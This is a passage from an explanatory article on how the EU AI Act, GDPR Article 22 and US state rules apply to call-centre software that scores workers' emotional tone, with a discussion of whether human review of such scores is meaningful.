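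Green expects improvements to oversight to have limits and proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. A private company has no electorate, but it could present the same evidence to its employees' representatives.

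Green's critique seems right about routine sign-off but much weaker when applied to appeals. Employers can also test whether it applies to their own reviews. If reviewers change 2% of scores but an independent audit finds that 20% are wrong, the company should stop calling the review a safeguard.

### Leaving it unmeasured

A company can also decide not to take the measurement. Green includes this option for governments, along with bans on uses that no oversight would make acceptable. There is a good case for dropping a perceiver-dependent measure when nobody can say whose judgement the score represents, or when the company can't afford to hear appeals properly. Often a plainer measure will do. A call centre can ask customers whether they felt well treated, and count repeat calls to find out whether agents solve problems.

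If a company abandons the software, its supervisors will still judge how agents sound, usually from a handful of calls. In a random sample of five calls, an agent who is curt on 10% of calls has a 59% chance of sounding fine on all five and an 8% chance of sounding curt on at least two. Supervisors may also be biased, and a company can't check by having each one rate 10,000 test clips. A company that drops the score should therefore also drop tone from its appraisals, or at least write down what supervisors should listen for.

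### What EU law bans and what it permits

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that date. "Workplace" covers everything from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

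The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of what the ban does and doesn't cover. The law firm CMS reports that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' emotions. The ban also covers software that monitors the emotional tone of a hybrid team's video calls, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

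The medical and safety exception is narrow. The European Commission does not accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a safety reason. The ban does not cover detecting a driver's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion.

The Commission reads the ban as excluding software that detects sentiment in written text, because such software works from words and not from biometric data such as a voice or a face. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, describes the Commission's example of software that analyses the tone of an article. An employee's chat with a customer is quite different from that example. The ban also doesn't mention biometric data. That limit comes from other parts of the Act, including the definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the ban doesn't use. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read the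 ban more broadly.

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is generally "high-risk", so companies may use it if they meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Software for monitoring or evaluating workers is also high-risk, even if it doesn't deal with emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a vendor can't take a system out of this class just by adding a person, because the class depends on what the system is for. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

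Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and disregard or reverse their results. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but Green's objection still applies, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias may not be able to resist it.

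The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties for emotion recognition and worker evaluation from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private call centre could therefore use an old product for years without Article 14 oversight. Improving the product might bring it under the rules, which gives vendors a reason not to update measurements that need regular revision. It's unclear whether a new guideline or prompt would count as a significant design change.

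Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, no later than when the exposure begins, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission approved the content of guidelines on this duty in July, but they will apply only once it formally adopts them in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

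### What counts as a person deciding

Whereas the AI Act mainly regulates systems, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

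An automated decision stays under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a supervisor clicks "approve" on every score. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. A vendor's score for rudeness might also count if managers almost always follow it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so companies need to check which version is in force.

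Some US states define human involvement more explicitly. A 2020 Washington State law, one of the policies Green examines, covers government agencies that use facial recognition to make significant decisions about people. It requires "meaningful human review" by someone with training and the authority to alter the decision.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, approved in September 2025, apply to private businesses above certain thresholds. They cover significant decisions, including pay, promotion and dismissal. Businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement takes a decision outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, employees gain rights such as advance notice and, in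 many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a person.

Both states' definitions cover the reviewer's training or knowledge and their power to act. Neither requires evidence that reviewers catch errors, so a supervisor could satisfy California's definition and still agree with the software about every call.

### One call-centre product, output by output

Suppose a private call centre in the EU uses a product that scores agents' and customers' tone from their voices, labels the sentiment of written chats and counts interruptions. The table shows how the AI Act will probably apply in December 2026. "Oversight" means the human oversight that Article 14 will require from December 2027, with an exemption for older systems.

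| Output and use | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Agent's emotional tone of voice, reported to managers | Banned |
| Agent's emotional tone of voice, shown only to the agent for training | Probably allowed, with notice now and oversight later |
| Customer's emotional tone of voice | Allowed, with notice now and oversight later |
| Sentiment of an agent's written chats, used in appraisals | Probably allowed, with oversight later |
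| Sentiment of a customer's written chats | No specific rule |
| Count of an agent's interruptions, used in appraisals | Allowed, with oversight later |
| Count of an agent's interruptions, shown only to the agent | Probably no specific rule |

No amount of human review would make the first use lawful. It may not help the vendor to argue that its score describes how agents come across to customers rather than what they feel. The European Commission's draft on high-risk systems warns against avoiding the rules by referring to "attitudes", and treats detecting an angry attitude from biometric data as emotion recognition. Renaming the score "professionalism" would therefore be risky if the software still judged the agent's mood by pitch and loudness.

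The European Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach the people responsible for HR, HCAMag reports. Under the Commission's draft, such a tool would still be high-risk even if only the employee saw the results, as with a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood. Feedback on interruptions is treated more leniently, because the draft excludes from the high-risk class tools that report performance data only to the worker, provided they aren't designed to press the worker for more output.

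Analysing a customer's tone of voice is the clearest case. The European Commission's draft lists call-centre software that does this to gauge satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human agent. The vendor has to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis. If managers then rank agents by how angry their callers sounded, they are also using the product to evaluate workers.

A simpler tool could report only that a caller's voice had become louder. Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition under the Act unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. The human agent, who can hear the caller's words, would then have to decide whether the caller was angry or on a bad line.

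In written chats, different rules apply to the agent's messages and the customer's. Scoring the agent's messages for an appraisal evaluates a worker, and the European Commission counts responsiveness to clients as part of a worker's behaviour. If the software also analysed how the agent typed, it would be using biometric data and could fall under the ban. The customer's messages fall outside both high-risk categories, but the GDPR still governs how the company uses them. Its Article 22 could apply if the sentiment label alone determined something significant, such as whether the customer lost access to an essential service.

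Transcripts of calls are harder to classify. If the product turns an agent's speech into text and scores only the words, the vendor can say that the product analyses text. But the text comes from a recording of the agent's voice, and the European Commission intends to assess linked components as one system when deciding what is high-risk. A regulator might take the same approach to the ban. Until that is settled, a cautious company would leave agents' emotions out of its transcript analysis.

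Counting interruptions falls outside the ban because the times at which two people spoke don't reveal an emotion. Labelling an interruption "hostile" might fall within it, if the software inferred hostility from the agent's voice. A label such as "tried to take the floor" could count as inferring an intention. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring *intentions* from biometric data. A detector of failed attempts to interrupt might therefore be lawful at work but high-risk as emotion recognition, even if nobody used it to evaluate agents.

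The call centre shouldn't wait until December 2027 to appoint a reviewer. If the product automatically cut an agent's bonus after a set number of interruptions, Article 22 would probably apply already. The agent who talked over a caller to stop a double payment would need someone who could check the payment record, hear the explanation and restore the bonus.
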